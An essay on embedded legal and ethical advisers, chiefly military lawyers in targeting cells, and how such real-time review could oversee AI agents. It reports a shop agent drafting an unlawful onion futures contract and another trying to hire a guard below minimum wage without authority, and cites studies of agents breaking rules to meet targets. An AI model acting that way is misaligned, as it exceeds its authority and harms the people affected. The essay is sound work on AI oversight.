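# Embedded legal and ethical advisers in the real-time oversight of AI agents

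## What an embedded adviser is and why one might help

An embedded adviser is a person or system with legal, compliance or ethical expertise who is present while others make decisions and can speak before those decisions take effect. The best-known examples are military lawyers posted to the rooms where commanders approve strikes. Hospitals employ ethicists to advise on patient care, and European law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer with a similar standing. The role could also be extended to AI agents, which are language models that plan, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. The operator is whoever runs the activity and wants it to succeed, which means the commander in the military example and the user or deploying company for an AI agent.

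An episode at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an idea of how this could look. In 2025 the company had one AI agent running a small shop in its San Francisco office and a second agent acting as its manager. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager agent drafted terms: 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling the difference if the market price moved. Neither agent raised a problem, and the deal was about to go ahead. Then another member of staff wrote that a US law of 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans contracts of this kind, and the manager agent cancelled the plan. (Both agents ran on models from 2025, so the episode says little about what current agents know of onion law.)

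### Four properties

Unlike that colleague, an embedded adviser is appointed to look out for legal trouble. Four properties define the role: the adviser is present at the time, informed about the task, independent of the operator, and entitled to speak before the act.

All four appear in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), in the articles on the data protection officer. An organisation must involve this officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every data protection issue and give the officer access to its data and processing operations. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and must advise the organisation on its obligations.

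Each property comes in degrees. On presence, WP29, the working party of European data protection regulators, recommends in its guidelines that the officer attend where managers take decisions with data protection implications. Similarly, an interviewee in *Much Common Ground Between Ethics and Hospital Leadership*, a trade newsletter article, says that ethics expertise is of no help to a hospital if the ethicist is "never in the room when major decisions are made". But an officer who attends the meetings does not watch each database query, and attending meetings about an agent that acts every few seconds is likewise very different from being present when it acts.

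In the onion case, the terms of the deal were enough to spot the problem. Often the history matters more. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material early in a session and later sends something outside the company. The sending would be harmless on its own, so an adviser who sees only that step has no reason to object.

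Independence exists to prevent capture, in which an adviser comes to serve the operator's aims. WP29 interprets the ban on penalties broadly, to include withheld promotions and even threats. WP29 also bars the officer from any post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, since the officer would then be reviewing their own decisions. On the entitlement to speak, WP29 wants the officer to be able to put a dissent to the people making the decision, and recommends that an organisation write down its reasons when it rejects the advice.

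### How the role differs from other reviewers

Other kinds of reviewer would have seen the onion contract at a different time, or had a different interest in it. A review board that rules before deployment would have looked at a plan for an office shop, months before anyone mentioned onions. Military lawyers sometimes do this kind of early review too. *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a 2021 leaflet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), mentions that they help examine new weapons for compliance with the law of war, separately from advising on current operations.

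An operator who approves an agent's actions is present at the right moment but wants the task done. Anthropic's shop agent had this safeguard. It had no access to payments, so it needed a human's approval before each purchase. Engineers call this kind of request a permission prompt. The person answering it might well have seen a reasonable price for onions and said yes.

An inspector works for an outside authority, holds legal powers over the operator and takes no part in its daily work. An auditor would have found the contract in the books after January. Courts act even later, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) criticizes them for answering legal questions about agents slowly and in retrospect. It proposes a system without a live human adviser, in which lawyers write their judgments in advance as machine-readable legal instruments attached to the agent, and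 software evaluates these each time the agent acts. This is a serious alternative to an embedded adviser, at least for rules that somebody thought to write down.

### Legal and ethical advice, advice and veto

Legal advice addresses whether the law permits an act, and ethical advice addresses whether anyone should do it. An incident at the office shop raised both questions. After someone reported thefts, the agent proposed to message the unidentified thieves and demand payment, then tried to hire the person who had reported the thefts as a security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that the agent had no authority to employ people and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Whether a shop agent should pursue alleged thieves on one person's word is a separate, ethical question.

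Legal and ethical advice can conflict. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) treat law as a lower bound for the conduct of AI systems. They argue that law does not address many moral questions and that breaking it is sometimes right, as in certain acts of civil disobedience. An ethical adviser may therefore object to a lawful act or, occasionally, defend an unlawful one.

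In practice, one person can give both legal and ethical advice. The professional rule for American lawyers, as given in the Minnesota Revisor's *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, requires independent judgment and candid advice, and allows a lawyer to raise moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as the law. The American Inns of Court's *The Lawyer as Advisor on "Other Considerations"* quotes the same wording from the American Bar Association's model rule. Clinical ethicists start from the moral questions. A draft of *Core Competencies 3rd edition*, the standard of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), defines their consultations as responses to questions about value-laden concerns in the care of a specific patient, in real time. Someone therefore has to ask first, so many ethicists are less embedded than the word "consultant" suggests. The University of Washington's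 *Ethics Committees and Consultation* notes that a single consultant is easy to arrange but brings one perspective, while a small group brings several but is hard to convene. This makes ethical advice on a fast-moving agent difficult, because a moral question may need several perspectives when there is only time to consult one person.

Most embedded advisers have advisory authority, which means they have the power to be heard but cannot stop the action. The ICRC leaflet leaves the decision and the responsibility with the commander. WP29 says that a data protection officer's autonomy does not give the officer wider decision-making power. An ethicist quoted in Relias Media's *'Uh-oh, the Ethics Police Are Here!'* tells clinicians, "It's not our job to tell you what to do."

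A veto is the power to stop an action. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) describes a software version, a "compliance and legal agent" that receives every action the other agents propose. If an action is legally, environmentally and socially admissible, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the agent replaces it with the empty action, and nothing happens. A veto works even if the operator would have ignored advice. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects an action, that action is lost, and no one can overrule the rejection.

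The choice affects who should answer for the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that where the named owner of a decision cannot stop, revise or narrow an action, the organisation assign authority before it assigns accountability. By that standard, it would be unfair to blame an adviser for an act they could only argue against. WP29 similarly holds the organisation, not the officer, responsible for a breach.

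### Where a reviewer can enter the agent's loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The language model plans how to make progress. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the plan into an action, such as sending a message or changing a file. The harness then feeds the outcome back to the model, which plans again. Because every action passes through the harness, it is also the natural place for a checkpoint. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a checkpoint as a point where the running agent pauses for human permission, clarification or other input. Clarification belongs on that list because advisers often need to ask questions before they can give useful advice.

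*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. The agent can stop for approval before each consequential action, act and then submit the results for review, or run freely until halted by a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. Reviewing results comes too late for an embedded adviser. Risk signals leave the adviser time to speak, but only if the software recognises the risk, and in the onion case neither agent did.

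Tallam divides the loop more finely, into seven points. In the onion example, the agent forms a plan (fix a price now), retrieves information (supplier quotes), selects a tool (say, email), fills in the details (400 pounds, 65 cents) and commits the action by sending the message. The response then comes back, and finally the system seals a record. Commitment is the last point at which anyone can prevent the act rather than undo it, and some acts, like sending an email, can't be undone. Most existing systems place their check there. Tallam thinks review is most burdensome at this point and the reviewer knows least about what the agent was trying to do. Reviewing the plan gives the widest view with the least burden, but most current agent software gives a reviewer little access to the plan. In plan review, someone examines what the agent intends to do over a whole task before it starts. The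 weakness of this approach is that plans change once the agent starts observing results.

A reviewer can also do more than approve or reject an action. Tallam lists six possible interventions: pause the agent, escalate the case to someone with more authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition is met, or roll it back. A good adviser on the onion deal might have suggested changing it to an ordinary purchase in January at January's price.

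### The argument in five premises

The case for putting an adviser beside an AI agent rests on five claims.

1. Someone with the right knowledge can recognise some harmful acts beforehand.
2. The operator or the agent would miss those acts, or would discount the rule against them.
3. The adviser learns enough, in time.
4. The adviser speaks candidly.
5. The decision changes, and the gain exceeds the cost of delay.

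The adviser prevents a harmful act only when all the claims hold. If each claim holds in 80 per cent of the cases where the earlier ones do, the adviser prevents about a third of the harmful acts.

To test whether experts can recognise harm beforehand, a researcher would give them a mix of cases that ended badly and cases that ended well, showing only what was known before the act. The researcher would measure the miss rate, which is the share of bad actions a reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good actions a reviewer stops. Stopping the onion deal might have been a false alarm. The ban, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts or onion futures* (2024), covers contracts made on or subject to the rules of a board of trade, and a lawyer could argue that a private deal between colleagues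 falls outside it. It can also be unclear which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list as candidates the place where a system operates, the location of its servers, and the location of its developer, deployer or user, and Anthropic's shop had by then opened branches in New York and London.

The second premise has to be tested on agents working without an adviser. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents harmless instructions and a performance target, then checks whether they break a constraint to reach the target without being asked to. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) study agents that already have the rule, and use theories of why people obey the law to examine why agents follow or disregard the rule. If an agent simply lacks the rule, adding a line to its instructions may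 be enough, and that costs far less than an adviser. If it has the rule and breaks it anyway, repeating the rule to the agent may not help, and the adviser has to warn a human.

Logs can provide part of the evidence for the third premise by showing when the adviser learned of an act and when the act took effect. Experiments can also vary what the reviewer sees. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor receives the task, the agent's instructions and tools, everything the agent has done so far, and the irreversible action it is about to take. The supervisor may let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. The test should also account for workload. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, software flags 2 per cent of them, and each flag takes an adviser three minutes to read. The flags would then take ten hours a day, so a single adviser would be present but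 unable to review them all in a normal working day.

Candour is harder to observe. The cleanest test would give identical cases to advisers who differ only in who pays and promotes them. Personnel records could also help if they show what happened to the people who objected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests having reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the agent's recommendation. This safeguard also provides a measurement, because a researcher can count how many reviewers change their minds once they see the recommendation.

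Testing the last premise requires comparing similar decisions made with and without an adviser, ideally with advisers assigned at random. *ReplayRCA* makes part of this comparison, because it penalises both missed mistakes and needless interventions. But its supervisor cannot talk to the agent, so the paper tests replacing an action and not persuasion, which is most of what an adviser with only advisory authority does.

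The comparison can be written down. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, m the miss rate, f the false alarm rate (counting objections as stops), and h the chance that the operator heeds an objection. Let H be the harm a bad action does, B the benefit of a good one, and L the cost of review per action, including the adviser's time and the latency, meaning the wait between proposing an action and being free to take it. The adviser is worth having when

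h × [p(1 − m)H − (1 − p)fB] > L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one action in 1,000 is harmful and costs $50,000, while a good action is worth $200. The adviser misses 30 per cent of the bad actions and objects to 2 per cent of the good ones, and the operator heeds half of all objections. Review is then worth up to about $15.50 per action. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the figure drops below zero, so the same adviser does net harm even when the advice is free and instant. If the operator heeds no objections (h = 0), the adviser only adds delay. The formula slightly undervalues advice because it assumes that operators heed good and bad objections equally often. An operator who can tell them apart does better, which is probably the best reason to prefer advice to a veto.

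It also adds up losses that fall on different people. The operator bears the delay, but the harm may fall on a stranger, so an operator's reluctance to pay for an adviser is weak evidence that the adviser isn't worth the money.

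## How lawyers work inside military targeting cells

The US armed forces have about 5,000 uniformed lawyers on active duty, known as judge advocates or JAGs (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*). Much of their work, such as wills, contracts and disciplinary cases, is similar to that of civilian lawyers. For the past few decades, some have also sat in targeting cells, the operations-room teams that identify, assess and approve strikes.

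### How lawyers got into the room

George Washington appointed a judge advocate in 1775, and for most of the next two centuries army lawyers mainly dealt with discipline. One who served in the Second World War remembered himself and his colleagues as "part of the overhead". Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, quotes him in *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (Articles of War, 2021), which draws on more than 60 interviews with legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel. Jones writes that lawyers in Vietnam were literally locked out of the control rooms where officers chose air targets. *Evolving Role of the Judge Advocate in the 21st Century* (Meier, 2020) describes other work they did there, helping the South Vietnamese decide which captives counted as prisoners of war.

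In 1968 US troops killed more than 300 civilians at My Lai. An army inquiry found that one of many causes was the soldiers' lack of proper training in the laws of war. The Pentagon responded with its Law of War Program, adopted in 1974, which required judge advocates to talk to commanders and their staffs, train troops and help ensure that operations complied with the law. Meier treats this as the formal first step towards involving lawyers in planning.

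The lawyers also had to overcome resentment, because many Vietnam veterans believed that the laws of war had helped to lose the war. Military lawyers answered that many of the restraints had been political, and they spent years telling commanders that actions they had assumed were illegal were allowed. Commanders without lawyers also raise false alarms by rejecting lawful acts. The cost-benefit formula in the previous section leaves out the benefit of an adviser clearing a lawful act that the operator would otherwise have abandoned.

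During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, judge advocates drafted rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and handled local people's claims for damaged property. The army made "operational law" a legal discipline in 1987. In 1989, the first judge advocate to fly from the United States to Panama with the combat forces carried a pistol, six ration packs and a small law library.

The Gulf War of 1990–91 was the first in which lawyers systematically advised on air targets. They checked planned targets in Iraq from a headquarters in Florida and from bunkers in Riyadh. Their position still depended on goodwill, and Jones reports that a prominent air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell after a "clash of personalities". During the 1990s, experienced lawyers left their legal offices to work beside operations staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army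 Lawyers Face “Legal Intensity of Military Operations”* reports that by 2012 a US Army manual called it commonplace to assign lawyers directly to fighting units.

### Article 82 and what it leaves open

The treaty rule on military lawyers originated separately, in meetings of government experts that the ICRC convened between 1971 and 1973 to prepare new rules for armed conflict. *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978) recounts that the Canadian experts introduced a duty to employ legal advisers, which had no counterpart in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The duty became Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Conventions.

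Under Article 82, states must ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". The advice covers how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol, and how to teach them to the troops. The duty applies in peacetime and in war.

The treaty defines neither "necessary" nor "appropriate". The ICRC accepts that one state may appoint advisers at nearly every level of command while another keeps them at higher headquarters and military academies, or calls on them only in exceptional situations. Article 82 also does not specify who the lawyer reports to, whether the commander has to ask for advice, or what happens if the commander ignores it. The European data protection officer has much stronger formal guarantees.

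Dinstein (2021) points out in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* that the United States accepts Article 82, although it has not joined the Protocol. The ICRC regards the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty.

### The law the lawyer applies

Three principles do most of the work. The treaty wording behind them appears in Merriam (2023), in *Inside IDF Targeting*.

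Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A house or a school can become a military objective if the enemy uses it for military purposes and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a building normally used by civilians is not a military objective.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Merriam, a US Army lawyer, notes that the commander has to weigh these two unlike things against each other. There is no formula for how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in order to destroy a rocket launcher.

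Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as warning people to leave, choosing a smaller bomb, or attacking when the street is empty.

Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but the core rules bind every state as customary law, according to a primer on targeting in the Iran war from Just Security, a law and policy journal. Both countries judge a decision by whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. A lawyer therefore has to find out what the commander knows before saying whether a strike is lawful, so much of the job is asking about facts.

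### One dynamic strike, step by step

*Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (Huntley, 2022) gives the most useful description of those questions. Huntley was a Navy judge advocate who advised special operations task forces between 2006 and 2016. The paper is one lawyer's account of his own job, so it is better evidence of what a conscientious adviser tries to ask than of what every adviser asked.

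Most of the strikes he worked on were dynamic, meaning that the target appeared during operations and the staff had hours or minutes to decide. The contents list of the joint targeting manual published by the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) gives the steps as find, fix, track, target and engage. Suppose that a drone has been watching a house at the edge of a town, and an analyst thinks that enemy fighters keep weapons there. (The house is invented, but the questions are Huntley's.)

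The staff first establish with reasonable certainty that the house is a military objective. The lawyer asks the analyst how old the intelligence is, how reliable the source is, and what connects the building to the enemy. Huntley would ask for "specific and articulable facts". An analyst might reply that men carried crates inside on two nights this week, which meets that request, or that the place looks like other weapons stores, which is much weaker. Huntley says this part of the job often involved "nothing more than asking questions", and that having analysts explain their reasoning aloud either confirmed it or revealed a gap. The age of the intelligence matters because buildings change use. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) analyses a 2026 strike in which outdated target coding still marked a school in Minab, Iran, as part of a military base.

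The next step is choosing a weapon, which the military calls weaponeering. Specialists recommend a type of weapon, an amount of explosive and a point to aim at. The lawyer asks why they chose that combination, and whether another would meet the commander's objective with less harm to civilians. The answer depends on the objective. If the commander only needs to destroy the crates, a small weapon aimed at one room might be enough. Huntley calls setting objectives the most important step in the process, and a lawyer who doesn't know the objective can't judge military advantage.

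The staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, which uses historical data, intelligence and computer modelling to predict what the weapon will do to the house and its surroundings and how many civilians are likely to be there. The estimate is not designed to account for passing civilians or secondary explosions, both of which matter when the target is a suspected weapons store near a road. The lawyer asks what the estimate is based on, including whether anyone has studied when the neighbours come and go, and whether a feasible precaution would lower the risk. If nobody has studied the neighbours' movements by then, there may be no time to do so.

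A high estimate can also change who is allowed to decide. Huntley opens with a scene from the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a girl stands outside the target building and the judge advocate tells the commander that someone more senior must approve the strike.

Jones's interviewees stressed that when the lawyer then advises on a dynamic strike, the conclusion has to come before the reasons. He describes a US task force in Baghdad, during the war against Islamic State, where the lawyers and other specialists each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When every paddle showed green, the commander authorised the strike. An official who worked there said that this sometimes took seconds, so the lawyer must have had little time for the questions above unless they had been asked earlier.

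The last step is the commander's decision. The commander can strike, wait, ask for more intelligence or drop the target.

### What time pressure removes

Deliberate strikes go through the same reasoning, but over days to months. Strikes in self-defence respond to an attack on US forces, or a demonstrated intent to attack them. They are formally a kind of dynamic strike, but fewer restrictions apply to them. The table is based on Huntley's account.

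| | Deliberate | Dynamic | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Days to months | Hours or minutes | As long as the threat allows |
| Who works on it | A targeting board at a senior headquarters | A targeting cell staffed day and night | The commander on the ground, with an operations centre coordinating the aircraft |
| Intelligence | Staff can watch the target and request more | Whatever is available at once | Whatever is available at once |
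| Collateral damage estimate | Formal | Formal, done faster | Often none, or a short field version |
| Where the lawyer is | On the board | In the cell | Usually in the operations centre |

Deliberate and dynamic strikes differ in how much is known about the target, as well as in the time available. A deliberate target is often something plainly military, such as an airbase or a tank, while a dynamic target may be a man in a city street whose identity is unclear. Lawyers told Jones that they had high confidence in the intelligence on planned targets but often saw serious gaps on dynamic ones. Lawyers therefore get the least time on dynamic targets, where their questions would probably help most. According to Jones, about 85 per cent of targets in the campaign against Islamic State that began in 2014 were dynamic.

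In self-defence, the senior person on the ground may be able to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. By law, the strike must still be proportionate and the commander must still take feasible precautions, but most of the procedure for checking this no longer applies. A specially trained controller may make a quick estimate of the damage, but this is less rigorous than the formal estimate.

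Defending a partner force is even riskier, because there may be no US troops present to check what the partner reports. The rules partly offset this risk by requiring the president or the secretary of defense to first authorise the use of force on a partner's behalf. Either can then delegate that power to subordinates.

When urgent cases get a lighter review, people have a reason to call a case urgent. Huntley cites a *New York Times* accusation that special operations personnel deliberately labelled strikes as self-defence to avoid the normal process. A former officer told the newspaper that under a broad reading of "hostile intent", even a car driving miles from friendly forces could become a target. Huntley replies that he would have wanted to know much more before anyone struck that car, such as whether anyone had intercepted a conversation about an attack, whether the car had just left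 a known bomb factory, or whether it had carried fighters before. His answer is reassuring about strikes where a lawyer asks such questions, but it doesn't show how often lawyers asked them. He also warns against treating every dynamic or self-defence strike as suspect, because an enemy without bases or uniforms offers few targets for strikes planned weeks ahead.

### Advice without a veto

Huntley writes that judge advocates do not approve targets and cannot veto a strike, and that their presence "will not ensure law of armed conflict compliance".

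Lawyers advise on strikes but cannot block them, mainly because the commander is accountable. Baker and colleagues explain that a commander answers for everything the unit does or fails to do, whatever the lawyer said. If lawyers could block strikes, commanders would answer for decisions that were partly someone else's. Another reason, according to Huntley, is that the lawyer is not the expert on intelligence, weapons or damage estimates and should not replace the specialists' opinions with their own.

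In practice the line between advising and approving is less clear. Jones's interviewees reported that commanders asked them "can we go ahead?", as if lawyers could grant permission, and one lawyer felt more like a chaplain because commanders came to him for moral absolution. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that in 2025 Admiral Frank Bradley sought advice from his command's top lawyer before ordering a second strike on a boat with survivors aboard. The Baghdad paddles blur the line further, because a red paddle from the lawyer would apparently have held up the strike. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that lawyers do not approve targets. The most likely explanation is that the commander had made everyone's agreement a condition of his own decision and could have dropped that condition.

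Commanders also have a selfish reason to listen to their lawyers. Dinstein says that a court sentencing a commander for a war crime would treat a refusal to follow legal advice as an aggravating circumstance. In his view, a commander who relies in good faith on advice that was not manifestly wrong cannot be convicted of a war crime, while a lawyer who wrongly dismisses doubts about a target could be charged as an accomplice. Legal advice therefore carries more weight than the lawyers' lack of a veto suggests, and a commander who has already decided still has a reason to seek a lawyer's approval.

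### Why waiting for questions is a failure

Without a veto, the lawyer has to rely on being well informed and being heard early. Huntley argues that both require lawyers to attend the planning meetings and work on the operations floor, and that a lawyer who is "sitting in their office waiting for the questions to come in" has failed.

Huntley criticises the lawyer in *Eye in the Sky* for joining the process moments before the strike. A lawyer who arrives then hasn't heard why the commander wants the target, which weapons the specialists rejected, or how confident the analyst sounded an hour earlier. He says that advice given without an understanding of the process and its inputs "would be merely a guess".

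A lawyer on call also hears nothing about a risk that nobody has noticed, as with the onion contract.

Jones's interviews show how easily a lawyer can be left out of a decision without anyone intending it. Some commanders want the lawyer beside them around the clock, while others prefer to page one when needed. A lawyer may be in the gym or on the far side of the base when a hard case comes up. At the Al Udeid airbase in Qatar, the lawyers' sleeping quarters were moved closer to the operations floor for this reason. Much also depends on the lawyers' own initiative. Those Jones interviewed described introducing themselves to each group of specialists, asking for extra intelligence, and requesting seats at meetings they hadn't been invited to. They also stressed the need to fit in. A lawyer who depends on invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who issue them, so the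 effort to stay informed could make the lawyer less independent.

### Israel's binding lawyers

Israel has made nearly the opposite choice. *The Tyranny of Context* (Schmitt and Merriam, 2015) describes a system in which military lawyers report only to other military lawyers. Their head, the Military Advocate General, is "subject to no authority but the law" (*The IDF Military Justice System*), and his decisions on operational law bind the armed forces. A commander who disagrees with a lawyer can take the matter up the chain, but only the Attorney General can overrule the Military Advocate General. Dinstein calls the arrangement unique and describes it as a de facto veto.

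For planned air strikes, lawyers work through a checklist and mark each proposed target as approved, conditional or not approved. A bridge that civilians use might be conditional, with permission to strike it only at night. Commanders may not attack a "not approved" target over the lawyers' objection. Approved targets go into a bank. The original approval may be months old by the time a commander wants to strike one, so the staff check that it is still a military objective and reconsider proportionality.

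A lawyer whose opinion is binding can still help the operation go ahead. Efrony, who was Military Advocate General from 2011 to 2015, writes that the solution was sometimes to find legal arguments to justify a plan and sometimes to suggest changes to it. At other times, the lawyer had to say quickly that an operation was totally unlawful.

The lawyers' position is much weaker on the ground. When Schmitt and Merriam visited the division responsible for Gaza, they found small attack cells that struck targets as they appeared, each under one officer. No lawyer advised the cell commanders. Lawyers helped to write the targeting rules and advised the division commander, who oversaw the cells, and any strike outside the rules had to be referred up the chain of command. A US targeting cell, by contrast, always includes a lawyer, though that lawyer cannot stop a strike. Former Israeli military lawyers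 also said that planned targets sometimes ran out within days of a war starting, after which almost all operations were against targets that emerged during the fighting. Israeli lawyers, who did have the power to stop a strike, were therefore absent from many of the decisions.

Schmitt and Merriam see merits in both systems. Israeli lawyers are less tempted to tell a commander what he wants to hear, because another lawyer assesses their work. American lawyers belong to the unit, and commanders speak more openly to "their" lawyer than to an outsider. Schmitt and Merriam were also somewhat surprised by how confident Israeli commanders were in their grasp of the law. The evidence comes largely from interviews and briefings that the Israeli military arranged, so it is a better guide to official procedure than to conduct under fire.

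Israelis have disagreed about whether lawyers belong near combat. The Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 war with Hezbollah, concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting and not spend crucial time consulting lawyers. Dinstein objects that the lawyers were attached only to the headquarters of large formations, where staff discussions are routine, and that it makes no sense to exclude only the lawyer from those discussions.

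The Volokh Conspiracy's more recent *How Israeli Lawyers Vet Bombing Targets* (2025) describes a wider role for lawyers. An Israeli military lawyer told a visiting group that lawyers vet every target unless ground forces are under direct attack and need immediate air support. Either the practice had changed since 2015, or "every target" referred to air strikes and excluded the ground cells. The writer, who is sympathetic to the Israeli military, adds that a local commander can falsely claim urgency to avoid vetting, and is unlikely to be caught unless he does it consistently and somewhat egregiously.

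## Whether military lawyers change what is done

Posting lawyers to targeting cells protects civilians only if it changes some strikes. The military record provides evidence about three of the five premises: that an expert can recognise a harmful act beforehand, that the commander would otherwise have missed it, and that the advice changes the decision.

### What the lawyers report

Laura Dickinson, an American law professor, interviewed about twenty judge advocates for *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010). She links effective advice to four features of the organisation. The lawyers work among the operational staff, they understand the rules and are committed to them, they have their own hierarchy, and they can have people rewarded for following the rules or penalised for breaking them.

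A lawyer can have all four and still miss many decisions. One lawyer Dickinson interviewed said the staff included them about half the time. Even if the advice was perfect and the commander always took it, it could not affect the other half of the decisions. That half may also have contained more than its share of problems, because staff who expect a lawyer to object have a reason not to invite the lawyer.

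Dickinson herself warns that the accounts may be self-serving. Lawyers have an interest in describing their work as influential, but even an honest one would find it hard to know whether their advice changed a decision. Suppose a lawyer suggests a smaller bomb and the commander agrees. The lawyer will remember this as a changed decision, but the weapons specialist may have been about to suggest the same thing. The second premise is about what the commander would have done without the advice, and the lawyer cannot observe that.

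The interviews are therefore good evidence that some lawyers speak up and some commanders listen, but they can't show how many harmful strikes this prevents.

### Comparing strikes with and without full review

A more direct approach would be to compare civilian deaths from planned strikes, which get the most legal review, with those from strikes in self-defence, which get the least. If review works, planned strikes should kill fewer civilians, but this could easily be true even if the lawyers contributed nothing.

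Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilians die in 2 per cent of strikes on isolated targets and 20 per cent of strikes in built-up areas, whether or not a lawyer is involved. Of 100 planned strikes, 90 hit isolated targets, because the staff could choose the place and the hour. Of 100 self-defence strikes, only 20 do, because the troops who need help are mostly being shot at in villages. Civilians would then die in about 4 of the planned strikes and about 16 of the self-defence strikes. The full review given to planned strikes has no effect in this example, but someone comparing the totals would conclude that it cuts the danger to civilians by three quarters.

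Time pressure and danger both distort the comparison in this way. When time is short, lawyers have less time to review a strike, but analysts also have less time to watch the building and specialists have less time to choose a weapon. Danger to troops makes a commander more willing to accept risk to civilians, and makes waiting riskier. To separate the lawyer's contribution from these factors, a researcher would at least have to compare strikes on similar targets, in similar places, with similar intelligence.

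Researchers might be able to measure lawyers' effect on decisions by using chance absences, since lawyers are sometimes away from the operations floor when a hard case comes up. If that happened regularly, and for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the case was, researchers could fairly compare strikes with and without the lawyer. The military would need to log who was in the room.

A military would also need to know whom its strikes had killed. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* (2026) describes how the US military handles a report of civilian harm. Staff first check whether there was a US operation at that time and place. If there was, they assess whether it "more likely than not" caused the harm. Many cases end there, without a full investigation into why the harm happened. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, where one of the article's two writers works, studied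 more than 200 such investigations with Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute. They found that the military relied mainly on its own records and rarely interviewed survivors or visited the site. A 2022 RAND study commissioned by the Pentagon similarly concluded that the department was working from incomplete data.

The gaps may be uneven. Staff have usually watched a planned target for some time and may keep watching after the strike, so they are more likely to notice bodies there than in a village that aircraft bombed in a hurry and then left. This would make reviewed strikes look worse than they are. Records of strikes also omit the strikes that lawyers prevented, which are their clearest successes.

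I would not read much into a simple comparison in either direction.

### How far experts agree on proportionality

The first premise is easier to test, because a researcher can give different people the same case. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) did this for proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians. Three of the researchers had already published a detailed account in Hebrew (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*).

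The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The academics resembled the people an army might consult, and about 70 per cent of them considered themselves qualified to serve on an official inquiry.

Each participant read about two attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a relatively small air base. In both cases, there was no less deadly way to gain the same advantage, so the only thing left to weigh was the number of civilian deaths. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose among four answers. They could permit the attack only if it endangered no civilians, permit it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they had no reasoned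 answer.

Experts applied the general idea better than the public did. The law implies an answer somewhere between no deaths and any number. Both academics and officers tended to give an answer in that range, while the public split fairly evenly among no deaths, any number, and a figure in between. On average, experts also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment on targeted killing, similarly found that the judgments of 331 lawyers and legal academics responded to the relevant facts.

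The limits on civilian deaths that people named varied enormously. The table gives the median of these limits, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

The averages are useless because a few people gave huge numbers. The officers' average for the headquarters was 11,448.

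To judge whether a group agreed, the researchers divided the range of the middle half of its answers by the median and set 1 as the highest acceptable result. For the academics and the headquarters, the result is (500 − 50) / 125, or 3.6. The threshold is a practical choice and a looser one would be defensible, but most results were well above 1. With Americans separated from the rest, the lowest was 1.15, for non-American academics on the headquarters, and the highest was 5.43, for American officers on the same target. Neither the academics' disciplines nor the officers' combat experience made any real difference to their answers.

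According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, American officers tended to accept more civilian deaths than Israeli officers did, although both armies teach the same rule. The Americans also tended to disagree more among themselves.

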